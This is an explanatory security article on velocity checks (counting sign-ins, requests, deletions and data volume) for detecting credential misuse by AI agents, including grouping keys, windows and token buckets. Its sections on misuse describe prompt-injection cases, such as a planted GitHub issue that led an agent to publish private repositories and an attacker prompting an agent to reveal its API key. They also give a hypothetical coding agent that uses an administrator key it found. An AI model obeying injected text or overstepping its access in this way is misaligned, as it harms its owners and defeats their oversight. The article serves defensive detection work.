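# Velocity checks against credential misuse by AI agents

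## What a velocity check is, and why AI agents change it

A velocity check is a rule that counts how often something happens and acts when the count is too high for legitimate use. Banks, websites and corporate security teams use these rules to detect when the wrong party is using a credential, which is anything that proves an identity to a service, such as a password, API key, certificate or token. *What are velocity checks?*, a glossary entry from the vendor Transmit Security, lists the usual things to count, including login attempts, payments and newly opened accounts.

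AI agents now sign in to services too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its surroundings, keeps track of its state over many turns, plans towards a goal, and acts through software tools or messages to other agents. A velocity check for an agent might raise an alarm when one agent identity signs in more than 40 times within an hour. This check has four parts.

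- Event: a sign-in.
- Grouping key: the agent identity, an account that an organisation creates for a single AI agent. The check keeps a separate count for each such account.
- Window: one hour.
- Threshold: 40, so the forty-first sign-in sets off the alarm.

Changing any one of these gives a different check. Suppose an employee owns ten agents and each signs in 30 times in an hour. A check that groups sign-ins by agent gets a highest count of 30 and does nothing, while one that groups them by owner gets 300. The response is a separate choice, and the check can alert an analyst, slow the account down or block it.

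Checks of this kind already exist for agents. Microsoft Entra ID, which manages sign-ins for companies, has a detection named "sign-in spike" that marks an agent as risky when it signs in more often than usual. The threshold is based on the agent's own past rather than a fixed number like 40. Microsoft calculates all its agent detections offline, after the sign-in, and warns that offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. They can therefore help an investigation, but they come too late to stop the forty-first sign-in.

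### How an agent comes to hold credentials

The simplest agent credential is an API key, a long string that a service issues once and a program sends with its requests. Many agents get keys that nobody decided to give them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for safer agent sign-in, describes coding agents that inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as an SSH key for reaching servers, a personal access token for the code host GitHub, or a publishing token in a configuration file. These are bearer secrets, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them, on any machine. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Of those servers, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, the standard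 protocol for granting a program limited access through tokens.

A program can also exchange a client secret for an access token. It sends its identifier and the secret to an identity provider such as Entra ID, which checks them and returns a token with an expiry time. The program presents the token with each later request and repeats the exchange when the token expires. Microsoft's autonomous agents, which run in the background under their own identity, sign in this way. Only the exchange appears in the log as a sign-in, so a count of sign-ins can show one for an agent that made thousands of requests.

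An agent can also have delegated access, where a user signs in and allows it to use some of the user's rights. For example, a chat assistant might look up customer records for a salesperson. The agent's requests depend on both the user and the agent, so a problem with either one can show up in the other's activity. One of Microsoft's agent detections fires when an agent signs in on behalf of a user whom the system already considers risky.

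A program needs an account to sign in to, whichever credential it uses. In cloud services, that account has long been the service principal, the software equivalent of a user account. Microsoft designed service principals for services with a known owner and a long, stable life. Agents fit this design badly because one may exist for only a few minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Microsoft therefore introduced agent identities, a special kind of service principal with no credentials of its own. A template called a "blueprint" holds the secret or certificate and obtains tokens for every agent identity made from it.

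This arrangement lets a velocity check count each agent's actions separately, because the logs record which agent acted. But a thief who takes the blueprint's credential can act as any agent under it, as Microsoft points out. An hourly count also reveals little about an agent that existed for four minutes.

Many agents have no identity of their own and run under a developer's user account. Microsoft advises against this, partly because its risk detections for user accounts are designed for human sign-in patterns and work less well on others. Ganesan's more basic objection is that the service cannot tell the agent's actions from its owner's. Any count of actions on such an account therefore includes both.

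### Three kinds of misuse

Defenders want a velocity check on agents to catch stolen credentials, hijacked agents and agents that overstep on their own, each of which leaves different traces.

With stolen credentials, an attacker takes a key or token and gives it to their own agent. The theft itself can be automated. In the "s1ngularity" incident of 2025, which Ganesan recounts, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, and used the AI command-line tools already installed there to search for secrets. The legitimate agent often keeps working after such a theft, so the service receives two streams of activity under one name and the total rises. Velocity checks suit this case best of the three.

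A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that an attacker has redirected, usually through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads during its work. In another 2025 incident on Ganesan's list, an attacker posted a malicious issue (a bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents in a public proposal for a code change. One broadly scoped token covered everything the user could reach. The attack needed no stolen credential or new machine, so only the agent's behaviour could reveal it, and a count of the agent's actions would have risen noticeably only if the extra reads were numerous compared with its normal work. Timing may not help either, since Chu notes that a planted document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session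 weeks later.

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a failed software build might find an administrator's key in a configuration file and use it to change the server's settings. Because the key is valid, the service would normally accept each request. Chu's survey makes the general point that authorised actions can combine to cause harm even when none of them is an attack.

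A velocity check can detect overstepping only when it produces more of something countable, such as refused requests. Microsoft flags an agent that tries and fails to reach resources it isn't authorised to use, and treats this as a possible sign that an attacker is replaying the agent's token. An agent testing the limits of its own permissions would leave the same record. The build-repairing agent would generate no refused requests, because the key it found worked.

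### From login counts to cloned phones

The idea is much older than AI agents. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed that a computer could find intruders by looking for abnormal patterns in its audit records. Velocity checks still use two of Denning's measures. An event counter is the number of matching records in a period, such as logins in an hour or password failures in a minute. The 40-an-hour check sets a limit on this kind of count. An interval timer is the time between two related events, such as successive logins to one account.

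Telephone companies had the same problem in the 1990s with cloned mobile phones, as *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes. Phones of that period broadcast two unencrypted numbers that together identified the customer's account and were in effect a bearer secret. A thief with fairly cheap equipment could intercept the numbers and program them into another phone, and the network then billed the thief's calls to the customer. Fawcett and Provost call this superimposition fraud because the fraudulent use sits on top of the legitimate use of the same account. The same thing happens when an attacker's agent runs on a stolen API key while the rightful agent is still using it.

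Their work also gives a good reason to count over a window. Fawcett and Provost failed to train a program to label single calls as fraudulent or legitimate. Honest customers sometimes make odd calls, and any classifier that caught a useful share of the defrauded accounts also raised far too many false alarms. So they added up each customer's calls by day and judged the day as a whole. One monitor in their system checked whether an account's night-time calls from the Bronx exceeded that account's daily threshold. This monitor has all four parts of the sign-in check above.

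They used the term "velocity checking", which they credit to Davis and Goyal (1993), for a different test. It checks whether one person could have travelled fast enough to make two calls, given where and when each took place. "Velocity" still has both meanings. Transmit Security's glossary uses it for frequency of use, and the travel test is now usually called "impossible travel".

### Why travel speed says little about an agent

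Fawcett and Provost give the example of a call from New York followed 20 minutes later by a call from Los Angeles on the same account. The cities are about 3,900 kilometres apart, so one caller would have had to travel at about 11,700 km/h, while an airliner flies at around 900 km/h. Two people are almost certainly using the account. The test needs regular legitimate use to compare against, and Fawcett and Provost concede that it rarely fires for a customer who keeps a phone only for emergencies.

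Identity services run the same calculation on sign-ins by people. Microsoft has one detection for impossible travel and another for "atypical travel", which also checks whether the places are unusual for that user. The atypical-travel test ignores some obvious false positives, such as sign-ins through VPNs (which make a user appear to be somewhere else) or from locations that colleagues regularly use. It learns a new user's habits over an initial period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first.

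An owner might run an agent in two cloud regions, Virginia and Frankfurt, for reliability. If the Virginia copy signs in at noon and the Frankfurt copy signs in two seconds later, the distance of about 6,500 kilometres implies a speed of 11.7 million km/h, a thousand times that of the cloned phone. Yet both sign-ins are legitimate, and nobody has travelled between the two places. Microsoft works out location by looking up the IP address, which for a cloud-hosted agent gives the place where a data centre's traffic enters the internet.

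Fawcett and Provost describe a related test, collision detection, that flags any two overlapping calls on one account as probable fraud. It fails for agents for a similar reason. A phone account had one legitimate user, who could make one call at a time, whereas an agent's owner may run twenty copies at once on the same key. The travel test also misses the other two kinds of misuse, because a hijacked agent and an overstepping one both sign in from their usual host.

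Vendors seem to have drawn much the same conclusion. Microsoft's lists of detections for agents and for workload identities, the broader class of accounts that software uses, contain no travel test. For service principals, Microsoft looks for unfamiliar sign-in properties, including a new network, country or type of credential, or a move between a hosting provider's addresses and ordinary ones. That last signal keeps the useful part of the travel test, because a key that has only been used from a data centre deserves investigation if it appears on a home connection, whatever the distance. Palo Alto Networks' *Impossible travel by a cloud identity* describes a product that does keep the test for cloud accounts, but gives the alert a severity of "Informational". For agents, velocity is more useful as a measure of frequency than of travel.

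### When the legitimate user is a program

According to Transmit Security, the classic frequency check assumes that bots and fraudsters typically work at speeds and volumes that people do not. A person logs in a few times a day, while an attack script tries thousands of logins an hour. The gap is so wide that the exact threshold hardly matters. A limit of 40 sign-ins an hour would almost never affect a human user, and a script making one attempt per second would exceed it in 41 seconds.

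The check worked by telling programs from people, since a program was a fair sign of an attacker. With an agent's account, the legitimate user is also a program. Agents act at machine speed, as Ganesan puts it, without a person checking each step. Every sign-in by an agent is automated, but Microsoft's explanation of the sign-in spike still partly reflects the older thinking, since it says a spike can indicate an attacker using automation.

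Agents also make doubtful cases harder to settle. When a person triggers a velocity check, the service can ask for a code from the person's phone, so a false alarm takes about half a minute to clear. Workload identities cannot perform multifactor authentication. Microsoft notes that agent identities can obtain tokens with no interactive session and without the device, location or multifactor signals that its access rules use to judge human users. A false alarm on an agent therefore either stops its work or stays unresolved until somebody investigates.

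Suppose the limit of 40 applies to an agent that processes invoices. The agent signs in 8 times in a quiet hour, but 200 times when it gets a backlog at the end of the month. In another quiet hour, a thief's agent uses the same credential to sign in 30 times, which brings the total to 38. The check raises an alarm about the backlog but misses the thief, because 38 is below the limit.

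## Which events to count, and for whom

The sign-in limit worked poorly for the invoice agent's owner, partly because it didn't count the requests that followed each sign-in. Those requests access resources, such as files or storage accounts, and return data. A defender can count sign-ins, requests, resources accessed or the amount of data returned, and an attack that barely changes one of these counts may clearly raise another.

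### Failed and successful sign-ins

An identity provider's sign-in log records both failures and successes, and a large number of failures usually means that somebody is guessing. In October 2026, Storm-0940, a hacking group that Microsoft considers aligned with China, tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports more than 151,000 failures in five days, or about 460 per account. Microsoft saw no attempt succeed.

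Storm-0940 also held stolen credentials for cloud applications from ConnectWise, a software company whose products have access to its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group's AI agents used four of the credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. A counter of failed sign-ins would have missed this, because the stolen credentials needed no guessing. A counter of successful sign-ins for each credential would have reached about 50 on average, over the limit of 40 in the earlier example.

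A failure count also includes only attempts that something refuses. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) describes an attacker who stole session tokens, which let a user stay signed in without repeating the password and phone prompt, and replayed them in bulk for ten weeks. Huntress, the security firm that tracked the campaign, counted more than 200,000 failed attempts and 497 successful sign-ins. For four days in September, an automated program at a single address signed in successfully at nearly 30 organisations. Access policies also blocked that address 1,052 times, but every block came from four organisations, so the others had none to count.

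The successful sign-ins were even harder to notice. There were 497 across 79 organisations, or about six per organisation in ten weeks, which no sensible hourly limit would catch.

AI agents may also produce fewer failures because they can correct their mistakes. Sysdig, a cloud security company, studied an AI-driven attacker it calls JADEPUFFER. In one sequence, the attacker went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. A rule that triggers only after ten failures might never detect an attacker like this.

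### One token, many requests

A program that exchanges a client secret normally receives one token per sign-in, so counting tokens issued adds little to counting successful sign-ins. The identifier on each token is more useful, because an analyst can use it to group an account's operations by token. Azure's activity log records a unique identifier for each token in a field named "uti", according to the identity security company Permiso. If an agent normally works with one token at a time and four suddenly overlap, a second program may be using the account. But a thief who presents a stolen live access token directly to a service causes no new sign-in or token, so neither count changes.

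Microsoft's 2026 investigation of an attacker it calls Storm-3168 shows how far a count of sign-ins can fall below a count of requests. Microsoft's *Research* listing links the activity to JADEPUFFER. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* recounts that the attacker used two compromised service principals in an organisation's Azure cloud. The attacker explored the environment with both, and also used one to delete resources and retrieve the access keys to storage accounts. The rates below are rough because Microsoft gave the numbers of operations as minimums.

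| Activity | Operations | Time | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service principal: discovery | over 300 | about 15.5 hours | 19 an hour |
| Second service principal: destruction and credential collection | over 150 | 35 minutes | 257 an hour |
| Main deletion run within those 35 minutes | over 100 | about 7 minutes | 857 an hour |

Microsoft observed five tokens issued to the second service principal. If each came from its own sign-in, a sign-in counter would have counted five sign-ins in the 35 minutes, fewer than the invoice agent makes in a quiet hour and well below the limit of 40 an hour. A request counter would have reached 150. With the same limit, it would have raised an alarm in under ten minutes at the average pace, and in under three at the pace of the deletion run.

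Thirty requests is a small number for one token. An agent that sends one request per second can make 3,600 with a token that lasts an hour.

The request counter would have been less effective against the first service principal, which averaged 19 operations an hour. That is less than half the limit, and many legitimate programs are busier. A sign-in counter would have recorded only about 16 sign-ins over the whole 15.5 hours if the attacker renewed an hour-long token each time it expired. Detecting this half of the attack requires examining what the requests were for.

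### What the requests touch and return

A request counter can count only logged requests, and Azure logs two kinds of operation separately. The activity log covers the control plane, where programs manage resources, for example by deleting a storage account or listing its keys. Resource logs cover the data plane, where programs read and change the data inside those resources. For storage accounts, the activity log is on by default, but customers have to enable and configure resource logs (Microsoft, 2023). With only the activity log, an organisation could see a thief fetch a storage key, recorded as a "listKeys" operation, but couldn't count the files the thief then read with that key.

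A plain count of requests also gives a hundred deletions the same weight as a hundred checks on whether a job has finished, so some rules count only one type of request. *Azure Storage Account Deletions by User*, from the security software company Elastic, describes a rule that raises an alarm when a single identity deletes several storage accounts in a short time. Storm-3168's main run averaged one attempted deletion every four seconds, so it would have passed a limit of five in about 25 seconds. It makes sense for such a rule to count attempted as well as completed deletions, because resource locks and deletion protection blocked some of Storm-3168's operations.

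Legitimate programs also delete things in bulk. Elastic lists planned decommissioning as a likely cause of false alarms and suggests considering exceptions for approved maintenance windows or for service principals that run automation. Exempting service principals is risky. Storm-3168 worked through a service principal, and if the organisation had exempted that account, the rule would have raised no alert during the deletions.

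Counting the distinct resources an account touches helps find an attacker who is exploring. A thief who opens a thousand folders has a far higher count than an agent that checks one queue a thousand times, although both made a thousand requests. The data comes from the same logs as the request count. For example, the Azure storage log fields that Microsoft lists include the path of each requested object. This count could have picked out Storm-3168's first service principal despite its slow pace, if the log included read operations and the account normally used only a few resources. It would be less useful for a backup agent, which routinely touches everything, or a thief who wants one large database.

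The count can also be too low, because a single listing request can return many resources. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that Storm-3168's second service principal listed the virtual machines and resource groups in two Azure subscriptions within five seconds. A check that counted only the subscriptions queried might have recorded two resources, no matter how many machines the responses listed.

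Clubic also reports that the attacker asked for the keys to a storage account that did not exist, and that the mass deletions began immediately after that request failed. An agent with a fixed list of accounts should rarely ask for one that doesn't exist, so requests for missing resources are worth counting separately. Legitimate agents also make mistakes, though, so a single wrong name is weak evidence.

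The remaining thing to count is the volume of data, which requires a log of each response's size or the number of files in it. This count catches theft that takes very few requests. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns hackers are exploiting password resets* quotes Microsoft's finding that the group Storm-2949 downloaded thousands of files "in a single action" through the OneDrive web interface. A file count would have risen by thousands, even if a request count rose by only one.

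But data volume is not always a good measure of damage. A deletion returns almost no data. A storage key is a short string, so the volume count would barely have increased when Storm-3168 collected keys that could each open a whole storage account.

Spending may be the useful measure of volume for a key to a paid AI model. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes how an attacker found an exposed dashboard for an agent at METR, an AI research organisation, prompted the agent to reveal its model's API key, and then used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the model credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. Tracking daily spending would probably have revealed the misuse sooner than counting sign-ins, because a program presents an API key with each request and may never sign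 in separately.

Several of these counts can rise in sequence. Microsoft (2026) has tracked intrusions since May in which unusual sign-ins were followed by large numbers of requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and by file downloads and email collection. An organisation that counted only sign-ins might have been warned at the start, but it would not have known how much the attacker took.

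### Why an address is a poor grouping key

The defender also has to decide whose events to add together. Counting events by IP address is an obvious choice because nearly every log includes the address, and it is effective against an attacker who sends everything from one machine.

In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group published a case that shows the limits of velocity checks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and assembled a framework of several agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, harvested credentials and fixed problems as they arose. They also changed IP addresses without an operator's help. The campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours.

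Spreading requests across several addresses lowers the count for each one. If 1,000 requests are split evenly across 50 addresses, each address sends 20, so a limit of 40 per address blocks none of them. A count by account or target would still reach 1,000 if all the requests used one account or went to one target.

The agents also ran inside the victim's cloud, so their requests could come from the victim's legitimate addresses. The victim might even be a customer of the service receiving them. Lists of known bad addresses would not catch these requests at first, and blocking the address could cut off the victim's own programs. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google says attackers can use compromised cloud infrastructure in this way to route malicious traffic.

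Grouping by address range sometimes solves the first problem. The attacker who replayed session tokens used six addresses in four phases, and Huntress concluded that blocking any one of them would have stopped at most one phase. But all six were in the same block of 256 addresses, so counting by block would have combined their activity. Storm-0940's sign-ins with the ConnectWise credentials also came from one range. Addresses are therefore still worth counting, but a check that relies on them alone would have worked poorly against the agents in Google's case.

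### From a single token to a whole organisation

Grouping events by account gives a steadier count than grouping them by address. Storm-3168's second service principal, for example, would have had a per-account count of 150 whether its requests came from one address or fifty.

Microsoft's storage logs include a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token behind a request, so a defender can group events much more narrowly, with a separate count for each token. This helps separate two programs that share an account, but it works poorly for limits because the count restarts whenever the program gets a new token. Storm-3168's 150 operations, for example, averaged only 30 per token.

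Counts by account can also restart if an attacker uses one credential to get another. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes an attacker who started with a developer's GitHub token from the s1ngularity theft and used it to extract the credentials of a GitHub service account. The attacker used that account to get temporary tokens for Amazon's cloud, then used those to create a role with full administrator rights. The whole sequence took less than 72 hours, and neither GitHub's logs nor Amazon's covered all of it. A separate count for each credential would have restarted at every step. To keep a running total, a defender would have to record which credential produced which and carry the count forward.

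Grouping events by human owner is one way to do part of this, since it combines a developer's own account with their keys and agents. It would not have covered all of UNC6426's route, because a service account often belongs to a team. Grouping by owner also makes small changes harder to see. An extra 30 requests are obvious for an agent that usually makes ten, but not for an owner whose agents make 5,000 between them.

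An even wider grouping counts downloads across the whole organisation. Storm-2949 repeated its file theft in every user account it compromised, and Microsoft thinks this was probably because different accounts could open different folders. An organisation-wide total would have included all the stolen files, rather than only those taken through one account. But that total also includes every legitimate download by employees and agents, so a theft has to be large to stand out.

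Some attacks span many organisations. Storm-0940 used the ConnectWise credentials to try to sign in to more than 2,250 separate Microsoft 365 environments, in sorted order and a few seconds apart. One customer might have seen only a sign-in or two from an application it already trusted. The burst was obvious only to someone with logs from many customers, such as Microsoft or Huntress. Counting across accounts in this way is one of the main methods for finding distributed attacks.

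A defender can also count events by the resource they reach. If twenty compromised accounts each read one file from the same confidential folder, each account's count rises by only one, but the folder's count reaches 20. Counting by resource works poorly when one account attacks many targets. If each of Storm-3168's 100 deletion attempts was aimed at a different storage account, each storage account's count would have been one, while the service principal's count would have been 100. Each grouping can catch attacks that the other misses, so it makes sense to run both on important resources.

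### Agents that cannot be told apart

All of these groupings depend on the log identifying who acted, and a shared key removes that information. Suppose five agents share one API key and each makes 20 requests an hour, so the key's normal count is 100. If an attacker hijacks one agent and doubles its activity, the total rises to 120, which could easily happen in an ordinary busy hour. With a separate key for each agent, the hijacked agent's count would double from 20 to 40 while the other four stayed the same.

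The shared key also slows the response. An analyst who does notice the increase cannot tell from the key which of the five agents caused it, and revoking the key stops them all. A sixth program using a stolen copy of the key would look the same as the five agents.

An agent that works through its owner's account creates a similar difficulty, although Azure's logs sometimes help. Permiso describes one field that identifies the application using a token, and another that shows whether the application is acting as itself or on behalf of a user. If a chat assistant has its own application ID, a defender can count the requests it makes for a salesperson separately from the salesperson's own. This doesn't work for a coding agent that uses a developer's command-line session, because the agent's commands and the developer's come from the same application under the same user.

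Giving each of the five agents its own identity solves much of this. An analyst can then disable the hijacked agent while the others keep running. Separate identities also allow narrower limits, since an agent that only reads invoices has no reason to delete even one storage account.

An agent identity shows whose account a program is using, but it does not prove that the rightful agent is using it. The service principals in the Storm-3168 case were ordinary workload identities, not agent identities, but they already had separate entries in the logs. The attacker's operations appeared under their names because the credentials were valid. A separate identity gives the defender a cleaner count, but someone still has to decide when that count is too high.

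### When one credential governs many agents

Microsoft's agent identities bring back some of the shared-key problem, because the credential belongs to the blueprint rather than to each agent. Datadog, a monitoring and security company, demonstrated an attack in which an intruder adds a credential to a compromised blueprint. The new credential works even for the blueprint's agents in other organisations' Entra environments. Datadog considers blueprints from outside suppliers a particular concern, since one "agent factory" product can create many agents with different permissions.

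If an intruder spreads 1,000 requests evenly across 200 agent identities created from one blueprint, each agent's count rises by five, which could easily pass for normal variation, while the blueprint's count rises by 1,000. The defender therefore needs to record which blueprint each agent came from and count requests at both levels. The agent-level count can reveal a single hijacked agent whose requests would go unnoticed in the blueprint's total.

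Adding a credential is also worth counting, and it happens before any of those requests. Attackers often add one because it can keep working after the owner has disabled the stolen one. Storm-0940 added application secrets that would not expire until 2028. Microsoft (2026) reports that Storm-2949 also tried to add credentials to a service principal, but the compromised account lacked permission. Legitimate changes to a blueprint's credentials should be rare and planned, so a defender could set the limit at zero and check every attempt to add one, including failed attempts.

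This is harder for an organisation that gets its agents from a supplier. If the intruder adds the credential in the supplier's environment, the customer may see only the later sign-ins by its own few agents. The supplier is then best placed to notice the new credential and count activity across the whole blueprint.

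## Counting windows and fixed limits

A limit of 40 sign-ins an hour could apply to each clock hour or to the last 60 minutes. The same activity can pass one version of the check and fail the other.

An agent that signs in every 15 seconds from 12:50 until just before 13:10 makes 40 sign-ins before 13:00 and 40 from 13:00 onwards. The check only raises an alarm, so all 80 go ahead and count.

### Five ways to count the same sign-ins

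A fixed window starts and ends at set clock times. The program stores a count and the start time of the current window. At each sign-in it resets the count to zero if a new window has begun, then adds one. In the example, the count reaches 40 at 12:59:45, restarts at 13:00 and reaches 40 again at 13:09:45. It never passes 40, so there is no alarm, although the agent signed in 80 times in 20 minutes. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, describes this as the method's main weakness because bursts on either side of a boundary can add up to double the limit.

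A sliding log has no fixed window boundary and gives an exact count for any 60-minute stretch. The program stores the time of every sign-in. At each new sign-in, it deletes times more than an hour old and counts the rest. At 13:00:00 the log still holds the 40 sign-ins made since 12:50, so the next one brings the count to 41 and raises the alarm.

A sliding-window estimate gets close to this with only two counts, one for the current clock hour and one for the previous hour. It treats the previous hour's sign-ins as evenly spread and includes only the part of that hour that falls within the last 60 minutes:

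estimate = previous count × share of the previous hour still in the window + current count

At 13:00:00 this gives 40 × 1 + 1 = 41, so the alarm comes at the same sign-in as with the log. At 13:30 it gives 40 × 0.5 + 40 = 60, while the true count is 80. The estimate is too low because the earlier 40 sign-ins all came in the last ten minutes of their hour.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other companies' websites, chose this method. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats reports that across 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the estimate differed from the true rate by 6% on average and led to a wrong decision on 0.003% of requests. The system let through three sources that were slightly over the limit and blocked none that were under it. These results come from ordinary web traffic. An agent that works in short bursts more often breaks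 the assumption that requests are evenly spaced, so the estimate's errors could be larger.

A decaying count has no windows at all. Each sign-in adds one, and the count shrinks continuously in between:

new count = old count × e^(−t/τ) + 1

Here t is the time since the last sign-in, and τ sets how quickly old sign-ins fade. If τ is one hour, a sign-in from an hour ago counts as 0.37 and one from two hours ago as 0.14. In the example, the count passes 40 at the 44th sign-in, at 13:00:45, and peaks at about 68. An hour after the last sign-in the count is still 25, whereas the sliding log would be empty. The count also reacts slowly to small excesses. At a steady 42 sign-ins an hour, it takes almost three hours to pass 40.

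The token bucket gives each agent an allowance in advance. Its "tokens" are just units in a counter and have nothing to do with access tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens an hour. At each attempted sign-in, the program takes these steps:

1. Multiply the time since the last attempt by *r*, and add that many tokens, up to the maximum of *b*.
2. If the bucket holds at least one token, remove one and allow the sign-in.
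3. Otherwise, refuse the sign-in.

Suppose *b* is 40, *r* is 20 and the bucket is full at 12:50. The first 43 sign-ins pass, because the bucket gains 3.5 tokens while the agent is emptying it. The program refuses the 44th, at 13:00:45, and then allows one attempt in twelve, so 46 of the 80 pass in total.

| Method | Storage per agent | First alarm or refusal | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 16 bytes | None | Up to double the limit across a boundary |
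| Sliding log | 8 bytes per sign-in, or 320 at a limit of 40 | 41st sign-in | None |
| Sliding-window estimate | About 16 bytes | 41st sign-in | Wrong when the previous hour was uneven |
| Decaying count | About 16 bytes | 44th sign-in | Slow to react to small excesses and slow to clear |
| Token bucket | 16 bytes | 44th sign-in | Allows the refill on top of the burst |

The storage figures use Guan's assumption of eight bytes per stored number, and a real database adds some overhead. For a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, Guan calculates 800 MB for the sliding log and 16 MB for the fixed window or token bucket. Few organisations have a million agents. For 10,000 agents with a limit of 40 sign-ins each, the log needs 3.2 MB, so there is little reason to accept the fixed window's error. Storage matters more for request counts. With a limit of 5,000 requests an hour, the log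 needs 40 KB per agent, or 40 GB for a million agents. A check that runs later on sign-in records the organisation already keeps needs no separate log.

All these methods assume that every sign-in reaches the same counter. A large service has many servers, and two of them can each read a count of 39 and write back 40 when the true count is 41. Guan prevents this by having the database delete old entries, count the rest and add the new one in one indivisible step.

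Separate counters in different data centres cause a larger error. Microsoft once counted failed sign-ins separately in each data centre, and an older Microsoft help page, *Configure smart lockout thresholds*, gave the number of attempts actually allowed as the limit multiplied by the number of data centres. Microsoft now synchronises lockouts between data centres, though the count can vary slightly. Cloudflare counts separately at each location, which works because requests from one IP address normally arrive at the same location. This would work less well for counting by credential, since an agent with copies in Virginia and Frankfurt sharing one credential would have two counts.

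### What a token bucket guarantees

The token bucket's advantage is a simple guarantee about how often a credential can be used. Take any period of length *t*. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens at the start, and the refill adds at most *rt* during the period. Each use removes one token, and the count cannot go below zero. The number of uses *N* therefore satisfies

*N* ≤ *b* + *rt*

Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* applies the same bound to bytes of network traffic. In the sign-in example, 19.75 minutes (0.329 hours) pass between the first and last attempts, so the bound is 40 + 20 × 0.329 = 46.6. The 46 sign-ins that passed are the most the bound permits.

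Over thirty days (720 hours), the same bucket allows up to 40 + 20 × 720 = 14,440 uses. A fixed limit caps the speed of misuse, but it caps the total only if something else ends the misuse. If the owner revokes a stolen credential after six hours, the thief gets at most 160 uses. If the misuse lasts three weeks, roughly as long as the attacker in METR's case kept using the stolen model key, the maximum is 10,120. The limit doesn't cap the damage each use does.

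The formula helps in choosing the two settings. The invoice agent's month-end backlog needs 200 sign-ins, and a bucket with *b* = 40 and *r* = 20 would take eight hours to let them all through. There are two obvious ways to fit them into one hour:

- Raising *b* to 180 increases the 30-day maximum only slightly, from 14,440 to 14,580.
- Raising *r* to 160 increases it to 115,240.

The larger bucket is much better for limiting long misuse, although a thief who finds it full can use the credential 200 times in the first hour instead of 60. The owner could also leave the settings alone and let the agent wait. Guan cites the payment company Stripe's advice that rate limits suit users who can change their pace without affecting the outcome. Invoices can probably wait eight hours, but the response to a security incident can't.

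Token buckets react slowly to a small excess. fanf (2026), a programmer who writes about rate limiting, points out that this delay is unacceptable when a service must never exceed a quota within a set window. If an agent signs in 21 times an hour and the bucket refills at 20 tokens an hour, the bucket loses only one token an hour, so the first refusal comes after about 39 hours. A sliding log with a limit of 20 an hour would raise an alarm within the first hour.

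Storage is rarely a reason to avoid the method. fanf (2024) describes a variant called GCRA (generic cell rate algorithm) that does the same job with one stored time per sender. Desgats objected that the average rate and burst size in this family of methods are not always easy to tune.

### A minute, an hour and a day

Defenders can run several windows at once because each responds to a different pace of use. Suppose an agent has limits of 10 sign-ins a minute, 40 an hour and 200 a day. The table shows roughly how long each limit takes to raise an alarm at three steady rates, and the most sign-ins it would allow in 30 days if it were the only limit.

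| Limit | One a second | One a minute | 30 an hour | Maximum in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a minute | 11 seconds | Never | Never | 432,000 |
| 40 an hour | 41 seconds | 41 minutes | Never | 28,800 |
| 200 a day | 3 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 6,000 |

The minute limit shortens the response time to a fast script by half a minute, which is useful if the script is deleting things. The hourly limit catches a program that signs in steadily without exceeding the minute limit. The daily limit reduces total sign-ins the most, but at 30 sign-ins an hour it triggers only after 200 have gone through.

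Limits over short periods also reduce the fixed window's boundary error. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, part of the documentation for the programming library `limits`, recommends adding finer-grained limits for this. In the earlier example, a limit of 30 sign-ins per ten minutes would have caught the 40 that came before 13:00. Guan's design goes further and refuses a request that follows the previous one too closely, but this could disrupt an agent that legitimately starts several jobs at once.

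Guan also describes a limit on concurrent use, which counts unfinished requests instead of requests per hour. If an agent normally runs one job at a time, this limit could reveal a second program using its credential, even if neither program sends requests quickly.

Every added limit can cause more false alarms. The month-end backlog already breaks the hourly limit, and a few extra sign-ins on the same day would break the daily one too. It makes sense to match the response to the window, for example by slowing the agent down when it passes the minute limit and asking a person to investigate when it passes the daily one.

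### Fixed limits already in use

The best-known fixed limits apply to failed sign-ins. For US government services, the standards agency NIST sets the limit in the authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). It allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator, such as a password or a code generator, on one account. The service must then disable the authenticator until the owner links it to the account again. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but a much lower cap would force more legitimate users to recover their accounts.

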